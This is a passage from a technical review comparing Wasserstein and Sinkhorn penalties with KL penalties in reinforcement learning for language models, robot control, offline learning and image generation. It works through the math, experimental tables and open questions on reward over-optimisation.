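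W̃(π, π_ref) = Σ φ(i) · π(i) + Σ ψ(j) · π_ref(j) − 1/λ

The last part is constant because the probabilities in the best coupling add up to 1. The ψ part depends on the policy, because the best ψ changes when π changes, but Na and colleagues say it doesn't and drop it too. With exact W1 and φ("cat") set to 0, the average of φ is 0.8 for the kitten policy and 8 for the table policy. Their distances from the reference are 0.7 and 7, so the ψ part is −0.1 for the kitten policy and −1 for the table policy.

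PPO treats the penalty on a token as a fixed number, even though φ depends on π. This still gives the right gradient because of the envelope theorem. The Sinkhorn distance is the maximum of a dual objective over all φ and ψ. If π changes slightly, the best φ and ψ also change, but the objective's derivatives with respect to both are zero at the maximum, so these changes have no first-order effect on the distance. Only the direct effect of π remains, which is φ(i) for each unit of probability added to token i. *Computational Optimal Transport* also states that the gradient of the Sinkhorn distance with respect to π is φ.

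This argument covers one position at a time. A token also influences the text that follows, and PPO counts some of the later penalties against it, so the size of those penalties matters as well as their gradient. KL's log ratios average to exactly the KL divergence, but φ averages to the distance minus the leftover term. The size of φ is also partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to every φ(i) and subtracting it from every ψ(j) leaves the distance unchanged. WPR can therefore reward or punish an early token for a penalty level that has little to do with distance. Adding the leftover term to each penalty would fix this with almost no extra computation, since the algorithm already computes v.

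### Whether ten rounds are enough

The values 1.02 and 10.02 assume that the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm has converged. In the first few rounds, tokens that are far apart hardly affect each other, because K is almost zero between them. Following the two steps by hand for such a token gives, after k rounds,

φ(i) ≈ (1/λ) · [ log π(i) + (k − 1) · log( π(i) / π_ref(i) ) ]

The second term is KL's log ratio multiplied by (k − 1)/λ, and the ground cost does not appear anywhere. After ten rounds with λ = 100, "kitten" and "table" are both penalized 0.40 more than "cat". The "kitten" penalty would take about 25 rounds to reach its final value, and the "table" penalty would take about 240.

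Na and colleagues use λ = 100 for all tasks. They use 50 rounds for dialogue, and their published settings for summarisation specify ten. They report that a model's ten most likely next tokens are on average 3.6 to 3.8 apart. If the algorithm uses these distances without rescaling them, ten rounds are far too few for most pairs of tokens, and the penalty on many tokens would be close to a KL penalty with a strength of 0.05 · 9/100 = 0.0045, compared with 0.005 for the KL baseline on the same task. The zeros in K could have the same effect for tokens with no near neighbour among those kept.

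Other evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Na and colleagues report that the truncated algorithm converges stably in their dialogue experiments. They also tried raising λ to 200 and, separately, running five rounds instead of ten. Each change roughly halves (k − 1)/λ, so both should have had a similar effect, but raising λ left the results unchanged and running fewer rounds made them much worse. A direct test would be to run the algorithm for several hundred rounds and see whether the penalties change. *Computational Optimal Transport* describes a slower version that works with logarithms and stays stable when λ is large.

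### Comparison with KL

In the main experiments, Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on two tasks: summarising posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering users in HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used 20% of each dataset to produce the reference policy, 40% to train the reward model and 40% for PPO. For each type of penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.0001 and 0.5 and reported the best-performing model.

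GPT-4o picked the better of two models' responses. Each comparison used 50 prompts, and Na and colleagues repeated it five times with new samples. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained policy won.

| Penalty | TL;DR, against the reference | TL;DR, against KL | HH-RLHF, against the reference | HH-RLHF, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL (the two policies swapped) | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
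| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| χ² | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

The Sinkhorn penalty did best in every column. With 250 independent judgements, a win rate of 0.608 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.67, so the advantage over KL is unlikely to be due to which prompts and responses were sampled. The repeats reused the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

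The other baselines are less informative than they look, because the penalty that Na and colleagues give for these divergences seems unsuited to PPO. Let t be π(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which training has changed a token's probability. Each divergence is the average of f(t) under the reference for some function f, and the penalty on a token is f(t)/t. The average of this penalty under the trained policy equals the divergence. But if PPO treats the penalty as a fixed number, its gradient is wrong for most of these divergences, because the fixed penalty with the right gradient is the derivative f′(t). Total variation should be the most interesting of these baselines, because it is W1 with every pair of tokens equally far apart. If its penalty suited PPO, the gap between 0.052 and 0.608 would measure what the embeddings contribute.

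For KL, f(t)/t is log t and f′(t) is log t + 1, and the constant makes no difference. For χ², f(t) is (t − 1)². A token whose probability has halved should get a bonus of 1, which would help restore that probability, but f(t)/t gives it a penalty of 0.5, which lowers the probability further. Total variation, forward KL and the other two baselines have the same problem. Na and colleagues attribute the poor results of forward KL and total variation to exploding probability ratios. The wrong gradient is another possible cause, so KL is the only baseline that is clearly a valid test of its divergence.

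They also scored the dialogue models on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. The Sinkhorn model got 4.27, and the KL model came last with 4.00. The α-divergence model got 4.26 without using a ground cost, so on this benchmark nearly all of the gain over KL was possible without one.

### Other models and code generation

The advantage over KL was smaller for other models. The Sinkhorn policy won 56.0% of comparisons with the KL policy when Na and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on the dialogue task, and 53.2% when they trained Gemma-7B to summarise. If the Gemma-7B result also rests on 250 judgements, its confidence interval includes 50%. A larger model may leave less room for improvement, since both 7B policies already beat their reference more than 90% of the time. Two sizes of one model are too few to tell whether the benefit shrinks with scale.

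The code experiment has the most trustworthy measure of quality, because it involves neither a learned reward model nor an AI judge. CodeGemma-7B wrote Python programs for APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. The reward was −1 for a program that did not compile and −0.6 for one that crashed. For all others it rose from −0.3 to 1 with the share of tests passed. On 5,000 test problems, the share solved at the first attempt was:

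| Difficulty | Reference (%) | KL (%) | Sinkhorn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 23.12 | 24.00 | 24.78 |
| Interview | 4.86 | 5.28 | 5.75 |
| Competition | 1.48 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| All | 7.84 | 8.32 | 8.79 |

The policy trained with the Sinkhorn penalty scored 0.47 points above the KL result. The difference is about 24 problems, as much as KL training gained over the reference. The experiment shows that a policy can still improve under the penalty, but it provides little evidence about protection from reward errors, because passing tests is close to the true reward here.

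### Which settings matter

Na and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the summarisation task. The standard settings have a win rate of 0.608 against KL.

| Change | Win rate against KL |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance between embeddings instead of Euclidean | 0.644 |
| 256 nearest neighbours instead of 512 | 0.572 |
| 64 likeliest tokens instead of 128 | 0.528 |
| 256 likeliest tokens instead of 128 | 0.584 |
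| λ = 10 instead of 100 | 0.552 |
| λ = 50 | 0.564 |
| λ = 200 | 0.612 |
| 5 Sinkhorn rounds instead of 10 | 0.328 |
| 30 Sinkhorn rounds | 0.536 |

Most of these differences could be chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 0.03. The fall to 0.328 with five rounds is too large to be chance, and Na and colleagues attribute it to insufficient convergence. But if that were the only factor, 30 rounds should do at least as well as ten. The number of rounds also changes the strength of an unconverged penalty, and β may need to change with it.

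The source of the embeddings made little difference. A 2B policy had a win rate against KL of 0.608 when its ground cost came from its own embeddings and 0.556 when it came from the 7B model's. Na and colleagues suggest that a policy works best with the token distances it learned itself. Developers can't easily use a specialised encoder instead, because the ground cost needs a distance for every token in the policy's vocabulary.

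The best β also varied, from 0.05 for summarisation to 0.0005 for dialogue. Policies trained with the Sinkhorn penalty beat the reference over a broader range of β than those trained with the other divergences, which makes the penalty easier to tune. But choosing β by win rate doesn't ensure that it is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant of the reward error, which a guarantee of the kind derived earlier requires.

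### Does the penalty follow meaning?

To check whether the penalty reflects meaning, Na and colleagues compared it with BERTScore, which uses a language model's embeddings to rate how similar two texts are. For each prompt, they scored the trained policy's response against the reference policy's. If the penalty reflects meaning, it should be low when the two responses are similar, so its negative should correlate with BERTScore.

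| Correlation of the negative penalty with BERTScore | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.173 | 0.017 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.216 | 0.175 |

The Sinkhorn penalty does better on both tasks, clearly so on dialogue, but both of its correlations are weak, accounting for less than 5% of the variation in BERTScore. BERTScore is also computed from embeddings, which often place a sentence close to its negation, so even a high correlation would not show that the penalty detects when an answer becomes wrong.

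In one example, they asked a model for the largest fair in Massachusetts and compared the KL and Sinkhorn penalties for each token of its answer. The Sinkhorn penalty was small when the trained policy preferred a token close in meaning to the reference's choice, and large when it preferred an unrelated token. The KL penalty was large even when the tokens were close in meaning.

### What these experiments leave open

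The argument for a Wasserstein limit is that it should reduce over-optimisation, but Na and colleagues did not measure whether it does. A test like the one by Gao and colleagues would plot true reward against distance for both the Sinkhorn and KL penalties. It would show whether true reward peaks higher under the Sinkhorn penalty, or falls more slowly after the peak. A win rate at the best β gives only one point on each curve. The Sinkhorn policy could win because reward errors do less harm, or because its penalty allows useful changes of wording that KL discourages.

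Testing the theory would also require the Lipschitz constant of the reward error under the token distances, and a distance between whole responses. WPR adds up next-token distances, so in the file-server example it would penalize the flipped policy at only one position, and very little if the embeddings of "Yes" and "No" are close together.

All the models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, far below the size of leading models in 2026. No one appears to have independently replicated the results yet, though the code is public and the summarisation experiment is small enough for a university laboratory to repeat.

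### Penalties on hidden states

Other researchers apply the penalty to a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes text. Hidden states depend on the whole context, so they can in principle distinguish two uses of the same token, which fixed token embeddings can't.

*ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, uses a Sinkhorn penalty to limit how far a model's hidden states move from the reference's. It treats the hidden states of a sequence as a distribution of points and penalises the transport cost between that distribution and the reference's. The model is trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. The reward is mainly for using the required format, with separate tags for the reasoning and the answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.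 A contrastive term also trains the model to write responses that reveal which written principles it was given. These principles came from the broadcaster's editorial policies.

A 1-billion-parameter model's score rose by 6.9 percentage points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and by 12.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Seneque and colleagues describe the GPQA gain as a relative improvement of 51%, which implies a rise from about 14% to 21%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so part of the gain may come from giving answers in a format that can be scored.

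It is hard to tell what the Sinkhorn penalty contributed, because the experiment compares GRPO alone with GRPO plus both the penalty and the contrastive term. And because the reward is for format, the experiment can't show whether the penalty prevents over-optimisation of a proxy for quality.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, start from the same objection to token-level penalties as Na and colleagues. Their method, GANPO, adds a penalty to DPO and similar methods, but the penalty is not based on Wasserstein distance. The policy and the reference read the same preferred and rejected responses. A discriminator network learns to tell which model produced the resulting final-layer hidden states, and the policy learns to make this difficult. GANPO uses one discriminator for preferred responses and another for rejected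 ones.

GANPO's discriminator resembles the critic that estimates W1, but a W1 critic must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it can't give very different scores to nearby points. GANPO's divergence places no such limit on the discriminator. If the two models' hidden states never overlap, an ideal discriminator separates them perfectly, however close they are. In practice a network may struggle to separate very close points, but that depends on its architecture and training. The divergence also has no ground cost from which to derive an Lε bound.

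Jiang and colleagues trained two models on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for answer length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy.

| Model and method | Without GANPO (%) | With GANPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 36.0 | 36.7 |
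| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 32.3 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 48.3 | 50.5 |

The gains were consistent but small, and they depended on the type of discriminator. With DPO, a transformer discriminator raised Gemma's score from 27.8% to 29.7%, but a simpler network gave 27.5%. A fixed penalty based on mean squared error gave 27.0%, no better than DPO with no penalty on hidden states. This penalty is the variant closest to W2 if the error is measured between the two models' hidden states for the same text, because it is then the transport cost of one particular coupling.

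Jiang and colleagues found that GANPO's benefit grew when the models chose words more randomly. When the sampling temperature rose from 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token, to 1, the DPO model's accuracy at following exact instructions fell by nearly 20%, and the GANPO model's fell by less.

They also tested how well a learned reward model and the discriminator judge text sampled at high temperatures, using a stronger reward model as the standard. The learned reward model's scores had a correlation with the standard of 0.14 at a temperature of 1.5 and −0.50 at 2.0. The discriminator's correlations were 0.59 and 0.52. This is closer to a test of over-optimisation than anything in the WPR experiments, because it covers responses on which the proxy reward fails. It suggests that how much a response differs internally from the reference can still indicate its quality when the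 proxy no longer does. But text sampled at high temperatures is often incoherent, while a policy that exploits a reward model usually writes fluently.

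## Experiments in control, robotics and image generation

Researchers used Wasserstein limits to train simulated robots years before Na and colleagues applied them to language models. Most of these limits are trust regions, which restrict how far a single update may move the policy from its previous version. A trust region makes learning more stable, because each update relies on data from the previous version and becomes less reliable further away from it. But it doesn't limit the total movement. A thousand updates of at most 0.01 each can move a policy up to 10 from its starting point, and the Lε bound on the reward error must then use ε = 10 instead of 0.01.

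Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *On Wasserstein Reinforcement Learning and the Fokker-Planck Equation*, gave an early theoretical example. They considered an agent that makes a single decision and gets a bonus of strength β for acting randomly, and they limited each update by W2. With very small steps, the policy's probability drifts towards actions with higher reward while spreading out, and the policy ends up proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. The starting policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the trust region affects how the policy changes during training but not the final result. If r is a faulty proxy, the final policy still reflects all of its errors.

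### Moving probability between actions

Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*, worked out the best update inside a Wasserstein trust region when the agent has a finite list of actions. They use the advantage A of each action, which is how much more total reward it should bring than the policy's average in that state. The update moves the probability of each action a to

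the action a′ with the highest A(a′) − β · d(a, a′)

where β is the price per unit of distance. This is the inner maximum from the dual formula for a capped policy, with the advantage in place of the proxy reward.

In their demonstration, an agent can go left, go right or pick up an object. The ground cost is 1 between "left" and "right" and 4 between "pick up" and either of the others. Suppose the current policy gives the three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and these actions have advantages of −1, 1 and 2.

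| Price β | "Left" moves to | "Right" moves to | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | stays | stays | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| 1 | "right" | stays | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| 0.2 | "pick up" | "pick up" | (0, 0, 1) |

A KL trust region would instead multiply each action's probability by a factor that grows with its advantage. It would always favour "pick up" over "right", and any difference in advantage, however small, would change the probabilities.

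The Sinkhorn version of the update spreads the probability of a over several destinations, in proportion to

exp( λ · ( A(a′)/β − d(a, a′) ) )

With β = 1 and λ = 2, about 87% of the "left" probability moves to "right", 12% stays, and the rest goes to "pick up". As λ grows, the result approaches the exact Wasserstein update.

Song and colleagues prove that every Wasserstein update raises the total reward if the advantages are exact, and that the policy converges to the best possible one if β shrinks to zero. Both theorems are about the reward used in training. If that reward is a faulty proxy, the second theorem guarantees convergence to a policy with the highest possible proxy reward, however low its true reward is.

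The experiments compared both versions with TRPO, which uses a KL trust region, and with PPO and A2C. The tasks were small standard ones, such as driving a simulated taxi, walking along a cliff and balancing a pole. On the taxi task, the Wasserstein agent delivered its passenger in about 75% of episodes and had an average return of −58. TRPO ran out of time in every episode without delivering a passenger, for an average return of −200. On the Chain task, the Wasserstein agent and TRPO were about equal, and PPO did best at swinging up a two-link pendulum. The Sinkhorn version usually learned faster but reached a lower final score. When extended to continuous actions, both versions also beat earlier Wasserstein methods on simulated walking robots.

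A more informative experiment changed only the type of trust region. With 1,000 samples to estimate the advantages on Chain, KL did slightly better. With 100 or 250 samples, which give noisier estimates, the Wasserstein trust region did better. Song and colleagues attribute this to the update rule, which moves probability only if the difference in advantage exceeds β times the distance, so small errors in the advantages often have no effect. The earlier theory leads to a similar prediction, since a penalty of strength β guards against errors that change by at most β per unit of distance. But the errors in this experiment came from sampling noise, which varies randomly between updates, whereas a reward model repeats the same error every time.

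### Ties and continuous actions

The update rule is incomplete when two destinations tie, as "cat" and "table" do in the earlier three-answer example when the distance multiplier is 0.8. Moving all of the "cat" probability to "table" gives a W1 of 8, which exceeds the cap of 1, and moving none of it leaves the cap unused.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2022) splits the probability between the nearest and the furthest of the tied destinations. If using the nearest destinations would give a total transport distance of c₁, and using the furthest would give c₂, the share that goes to the nearest is (c₂ − ε)/(c₂ − c₁), where ε is the cap. In the example, this is (8 − 1)/(8 − 0), or 7/8. The remaining eighth of the "cat" probability, 0.1, moves to "table", which uses up the cap exactly. Terpin and colleagues compared their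 method with an earlier version of Song and colleagues' method, which doesn't split ties. On the taxi task, 72% of the updates from that earlier version broke its own trust region, and its final policies were worse.

Terpin and colleagues' main contribution is a method for continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. The agent then has infinitely many actions, but they proved that finding the best policy update still reduces to finding one number, the penalty per unit of distance moved. In practice, they use samples to approximate the best action to move towards, then adjust a neural network towards it. Over ten runs per task, the method matched the best alternative on most continuous tasks and beat it by more than 50% on a simulated swimmer.

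They also show a case where a KL trust region fails completely. Suppose a policy always steps down at a point on the cliff where the best policy steps right. The KL divergence between the two is infinite, so TRPO cannot make the switch under any finite KL limit. The transport cost is the distance between "down" and "right", weighted by how often the agent reaches that point.

### Wasserstein directions with KL limits

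Wasserstein geometry can also give the direction of an update without limiting its size. In *Wasserstein Policy Optimization*, Pfau, Davies and colleagues (2025) start from the change in policy that raises the expected reward fastest for a given small W2 movement. This change moves each action in the direction that most steeply increases the Q-function, the expected total reward after that action. A neural network can't move every action independently, so they choose the parameter change that comes closest to this motion, as measured by KL.

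Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the Q-function is −a²/2, which is highest at a = 0. Its slope at action a is −a, which averages −1 over the policy, so the mean moves towards zero. The standard deviation also shrinks, because actions far from the mean are pulled back towards it. For normal distributions, this update is the same on average as the ordinary policy gradient, which uses the value of each sampled action instead of the slope, but using the slope can make the update much less noisy. For example, if the Q-function is a straight line, every sample gives the same update to the mean.

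Pfau and colleagues limit the size of each step with a KL penalty between the current policy and a past one. Without this penalty, the policy became deterministic too early and failed to learn. They note that a Wasserstein penalty would fit the mathematics better, but they left it to future work because KL worked well enough.

Their method performed about as well as leading methods on most tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, where agents control simulated bodies. When one agent controlled up to five humanoids at once, with 105 action dimensions, it learned faster than the others but reached a similar final level. It also scored slightly higher than the earlier method MPO at controlling the magnets of a simulated fusion reactor. These results support using slopes in high dimensions, but they aren't evidence for a Wasserstein limit because the method doesn't have one.

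### Robot policies in 2026

The most recent trust-region method, *JKO-GRPO* (Kwon, Bai and colleagues, 2026), is for robots that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these robots use flow matching, in which a model starts from random noise and follows a learned velocity field until the noise becomes an action or an image. *JKO-GRPO* adds a Wasserstein step to Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow-matching models.

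At a given moment, the robot's current policy generates eight possible movements x₁ to x₈. The simulator plays out each one, and its success relative to the others gives its advantage. For each movement xᵢ, the method looks for

the movement xⱼ with the highest Aⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2τ)

A small τ penalizes long moves heavily. The rule is the same as Song and colleagues' with a squared distance, but restricted to the eight samples. To make it less sensitive to noise, Kwon and colleagues average the moves, giving most of the weight to those that score highest. They then train the model so that the noise that produced xᵢ produces this average instead. The method does not penalize moving away from the original model.

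They started from π0.5, an existing robot model, and measured how often it completed its tasks:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning (%) | Flow-GRPO (%) | JKO-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, 400 iterations | 56.2 | 84.7 | 90.3 |
| LIBERO, 40 iterations | 77.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| MetaWorld, 40 iterations | 47.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 |

JKO-GRPO beat Flow-GRPO on each of 13 ManiSkill scenes not seen in training, by 8.5 points on average. Most of the improvement came from grasping objects more reliably. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the one-point differences on LIBERO and MetaWorld mean little. Kwon and colleagues also chose the settings for those two benchmarks using the same starting positions as in the final scoring.

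Part of the gain on ManiSkill comes from restarting the simulator at random points in an episode, which has nothing to do with transport. Without restarts, Flow-GRPO succeeded 79.0% of the time after 160 iterations. Training the model to imitate successful movements from the same group, regardless of distance, raised this to 81.4%, and the transport targets raised it to 83.6%. So about half of this 4.6-point improvement came from taking distance into account.

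The transport cost alone did not keep training stable. Flow-GRPO also clips the probability ratios between the new and old policies, so a sample stops affecting the update once its ratio has changed too much. When Kwon and colleagues removed the clipping, the success rate was higher after 80 iterations (81.7% instead of 77.2%) but lower after 200 (84.5% instead of 89.6%). They explain that the transport cost limits how far movements shift but lets probability ratios drift. Developers of language models might want to combine a Wasserstein limit with a KL limit for a similar reason.

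None of these robot experiments tests over-optimisation, because the reward is whether the robot completed the task, which is close to the true reward.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed reference. The agent learns only from a record of past behaviour, for example when experiments on patients or in traffic would be dangerous. It estimates a Q-function from the record and looks for actions with high estimates. These estimates tend to be too high for actions that aren't in the record, so an unrestricted agent picks overrated actions. This closely resembles over-optimisation, with the estimated Q-function as the proxy reward and the recorded behaviour as the reference policy.

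Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared four penalties in this setting: W1, two ways of estimating KL, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar samples are within and between two distributions. They used four simulated walking robots, each with five datasets from partially trained policies with different amounts of added noise. For each penalty and robot, they tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths.

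With these settings tuned, no distance penalty was consistently better or worse than the others. All of them clearly improved on the recorded behaviour, whereas a standard algorithm without a penalty worked for only one of the four robots.

The W1 penalty was more sensitive to its settings than MMD or the direct estimate of KL. The likely cause is the critic network that estimates W1, because KL was also more sensitive when Wu, Tucker and Nachum estimated it with a critic. They chose the best settings by running the agents in the real environment, which in effect used the true reward. The estimated Q-values did not reliably show which settings worked. Developers who can't test in the real environment would therefore have to guess, and a less sensitive penalty would be more useful to them. Comparing penalties at the same settings can also mislead, since KL wrongly appeared worse than MMD at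 the settings that suited MMD.

Later evidence is thin. *BRAC+* (2021) found that an MMD penalty can push a policy towards actions that the record hardly contains. The same can happen with a Wasserstein penalty. Suppose recorded drivers avoid an obstacle by steering left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time, and the new policy must choose a single direction:

| Distance from the recorded behaviour | Always straight on (0) | Always right (+1) |
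|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 1 |
| W2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| KL (nats) | infinite | 0.69 |

W2 penalizes driving straight into the obstacle less than steering to one side, because "straight on" is close to both of the recorded actions. W1 penalizes the two choices equally, and KL correctly penalizes driving straight more. A ground cost that placed "straight on" far from both sides would fix the problem with W2 and W1, but the plain distance between steering angles doesn't.

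Researchers have continued to develop Wasserstein penalties for offline learning, for example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (2025). The 2026 survey by Zhu and colleagues covers many such methods but concentrates on how they work, because performance comparisons depend heavily on tasks and settings. The result from Wu, Tucker and Nachum therefore remains the most direct comparison, although it covers only simple robots and distances between single actions.

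### Why image models collapse

Image generators can also be trained on a reward, such as how well a picture matches its caption. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, studied a simple way to do this. In each round, the model generates images, and developers train it on these images with a weight of exp(τ · r(x)) on an image x with reward r(x). If the model learns the weighted distribution perfectly, each round multiplies the probability of every image by its weight. After N rounds,

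q_N(x) ∝ q(x) · exp( N · τ · r(x) )

where q is the original distribution. Suppose two images start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, with τ = 1. After 10 rounds the better image is 2.7 times as likely as the other, and after 100 rounds it is about 22,000 times as likely. In the limit, the model generates only the image with the highest reward.

This formula matches the one for the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(Nτ). Each extra round therefore weakens the equivalent KL penalty, which approaches zero as training continues.

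Even if the reward measured quality perfectly, the model would still collapse to drawing one picture over and over. Loss of diversity is therefore a separate problem from over-optimisation, though limiting how far the model moves from its reference can reduce both.

A W2 cap directly limits how much diversity a policy can lose in training. The standard deviation of the policy's outputs, measured with the same ground metric, can differ from that of the reference by at most the W2 distance between them. If the reference has a standard deviation of 10 and the cap is 2, the trained policy must keep a standard deviation of at least 8. A KL cap gives no such guarantee, because restricting the model to 1% of its original outputs produces a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats, and that 1% could be nearly identical pictures.

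### Computing the W2 penalty from velocities

W2 between two image models takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so Fan and colleagues penalise an upper bound. The trained model and the reference model start from the same noise, and each follows its own velocity field to produce an image. Pairing these images is one possible coupling, so W2 can't be larger than the root-mean-square distance between paired images.

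The gap between the two paths grows for two reasons. The models may have different velocities at the same point, and once the paths have separated, the reference's velocity also differs between the two points. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the reference's velocity field, the second effect adds at most K times the current gap. A standard inequality for such growth, named after Thomas Grönwall, then gives

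W2² ≤ e²ᴷ · average of ‖v(x, t) − v_ref(x, t)‖²

where v and v_ref are the two velocity fields, and the average is over times t and over the points x that the trained model passes through. Fan and colleagues add the squared difference in velocities to the training loss, multiplied by a strength α. This requires only one extra evaluation of the reference model for each training point.

The bound can be very loose. With K = 5, the factor e²ᴷ is about 22,000. A small difference in velocities keeps W2 small relative to that factor, but gives little information about the actual distance. The ground cost is the Euclidean distance between the numbers that represent each image, which need not match differences in what the images show.

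The velocity penalty is also similar to a KL penalty. Flow-GRPO adds noise to each generation step, which makes KL easy to compute. Kwon and colleagues give its KL penalty at each step as the squared difference between the two models' average steps, divided by twice the variance of the noise. The average steps differ only because the velocities differ, so this KL penalty is also a weighted average of ‖v − v_ref‖². It differs from the velocity penalty mainly by giving more weight to the later stages of generation. The success of a velocity penalty in flow-matching models is therefore not evidence that Wasserstein distance works better than KL.

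### Reward and diversity in Stable Diffusion 3

Fan and colleagues first tested the penalty on small models. One model generated handwritten digits and got a reward for even numbers. Without a penalty it collapsed, but as the penalty weight α rose to 0.8, the digits became more varied with little loss of reward, because many different images earn nearly the full reward. A second task rewarded small colour images for being easy to compress. Raising α from 0 to 1 kept the model closer to the reference but lowered the reward, because the most compressible images are unlike ordinary photographs.

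They then trained Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator, with a reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The prompts described unusual or exact arrangements, such as "a banana on the left of an apple". They compared their method with RAFT and ReFT, two other methods that train a model on its own high-reward images.

Without the penalty, all three methods reached high rewards but produced nearly identical images for a given prompt, such as a cat in the sky. With the penalty at α = 1, they produced varied images that still matched the prompt. The penalty therefore seems to prevent this collapse regardless of the training method. Fan and colleagues judged that their method placed objects more accurately than the other two.

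These comparisons rely mostly on example images, so it is hard to say how much lower the reward is when the images are more diverse. The experiments compare a penalty with no penalty, so they don't show whether a KL penalty would have preserved diversity equally well. CLIP is also a learned proxy and has errors. To find out whether the penalty limits the harm from those errors, people would have to rate the images at several values of α, to see whether their ratings fall while the CLIP score rises.

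## Wasserstein uncertainty sets for rewards and preference data

The methods described so far limit how far the policy moves and take the proxy reward as given. Other researchers apply the Wasserstein distance to the reward or the preference data. They assume that the true reward, or the preferences of future users, lies within some distance of what they measured, and look for the policy that performs best in the worst case within that distance. They do not limit how far the policy moves. Wang, Liu and Blanchet do this for rewards in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

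### The set of plausible rewards

For a given prompt, the proxy's scores for all possible responses form a vector, such as (3, 2, 0) for three responses. Users disagree, so each has their own score vector, and the population is a distribution over these vectors. Wang, Liu and Blanchet measure the distance between two vectors by adding up the absolute differences between their entries, so (3, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 1) are 3 apart. Their uncertainty set uses this distance as the ground cost and contains every distribution of score vectors within a Wasserstein distance δ of the proxy's vector.

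The set of distributions reduces to a ball of radius δ around the proxy's score vector. A policy's average reward over all users depends only on the users' average vector. The proxy is a single vector, so the only possible coupling moves all the probability from it to the users' vectors, and W1 is the users' average distance from the proxy. The average vector can't be further from the proxy than the users are on average, so it lies within δ. Conversely, any vector within δ of the proxy is the average of a population in which every user has that vector.

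This also means that disagreement between users has no effect by itself. If half of the users have the vector (5, 2, 0) and half have (1, 2, 0), the Wasserstein distance from the proxy is 2, but the average is exactly the proxy, (3, 2, 0). Developers who started from the ball, without mentioning transport, would get the same method.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

The usual robust approach chooses the policy with the highest average reward under the worst vector in the ball. The worst vector subtracts δ from the response that the policy gives most often, so the approach maximises

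average proxy reward − δ · (probability of the most likely response)

The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, not on which response it favours. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that this is too pessimistic and minimise the worst-case regret instead. For each vector in the ball, they compare the policy with the best policy for that vector.

Finding the largest regret is straightforward. The best policy for a given vector always gives a single response i. If the adversary raises the true reward of response i by δ, that policy gains δ, while the chosen policy π gains only δ · πᵢ. The largest regret is therefore

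max over i of { r̂ᵢ − average proxy reward of π + δ · (1 − πᵢ) }

The adversary can use its whole budget on the response with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, which has a high score but too little probability.

With scores of (3, 2, 0) and δ = 2, a policy that always gives the first response has a worst-case regret of 1, which occurs if the second response is really worth 4. Giving the second response a quarter of the time lowers the worst-case regret to 0.75.

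### How the best policy spreads its probability

The policy with the lowest worst-case regret follows a rule known as water-filling. The rule lowers a threshold t from the top score until the amounts by which the scores exceed t add up to δ. Each response's probability is its excess over t divided by δ.

For δ = 2, the threshold is 1.5. The first two scores exceed it by 1.5 and 0.5, which gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. For δ = 0.5, the threshold is 2.5, and only the first score exceeds it. For δ = 8, the threshold is −1, and the excesses are 4, 3 and 1.

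| δ | Lowest worst-case regret | Highest worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 8 | (0.5, 0.375, 0.125) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

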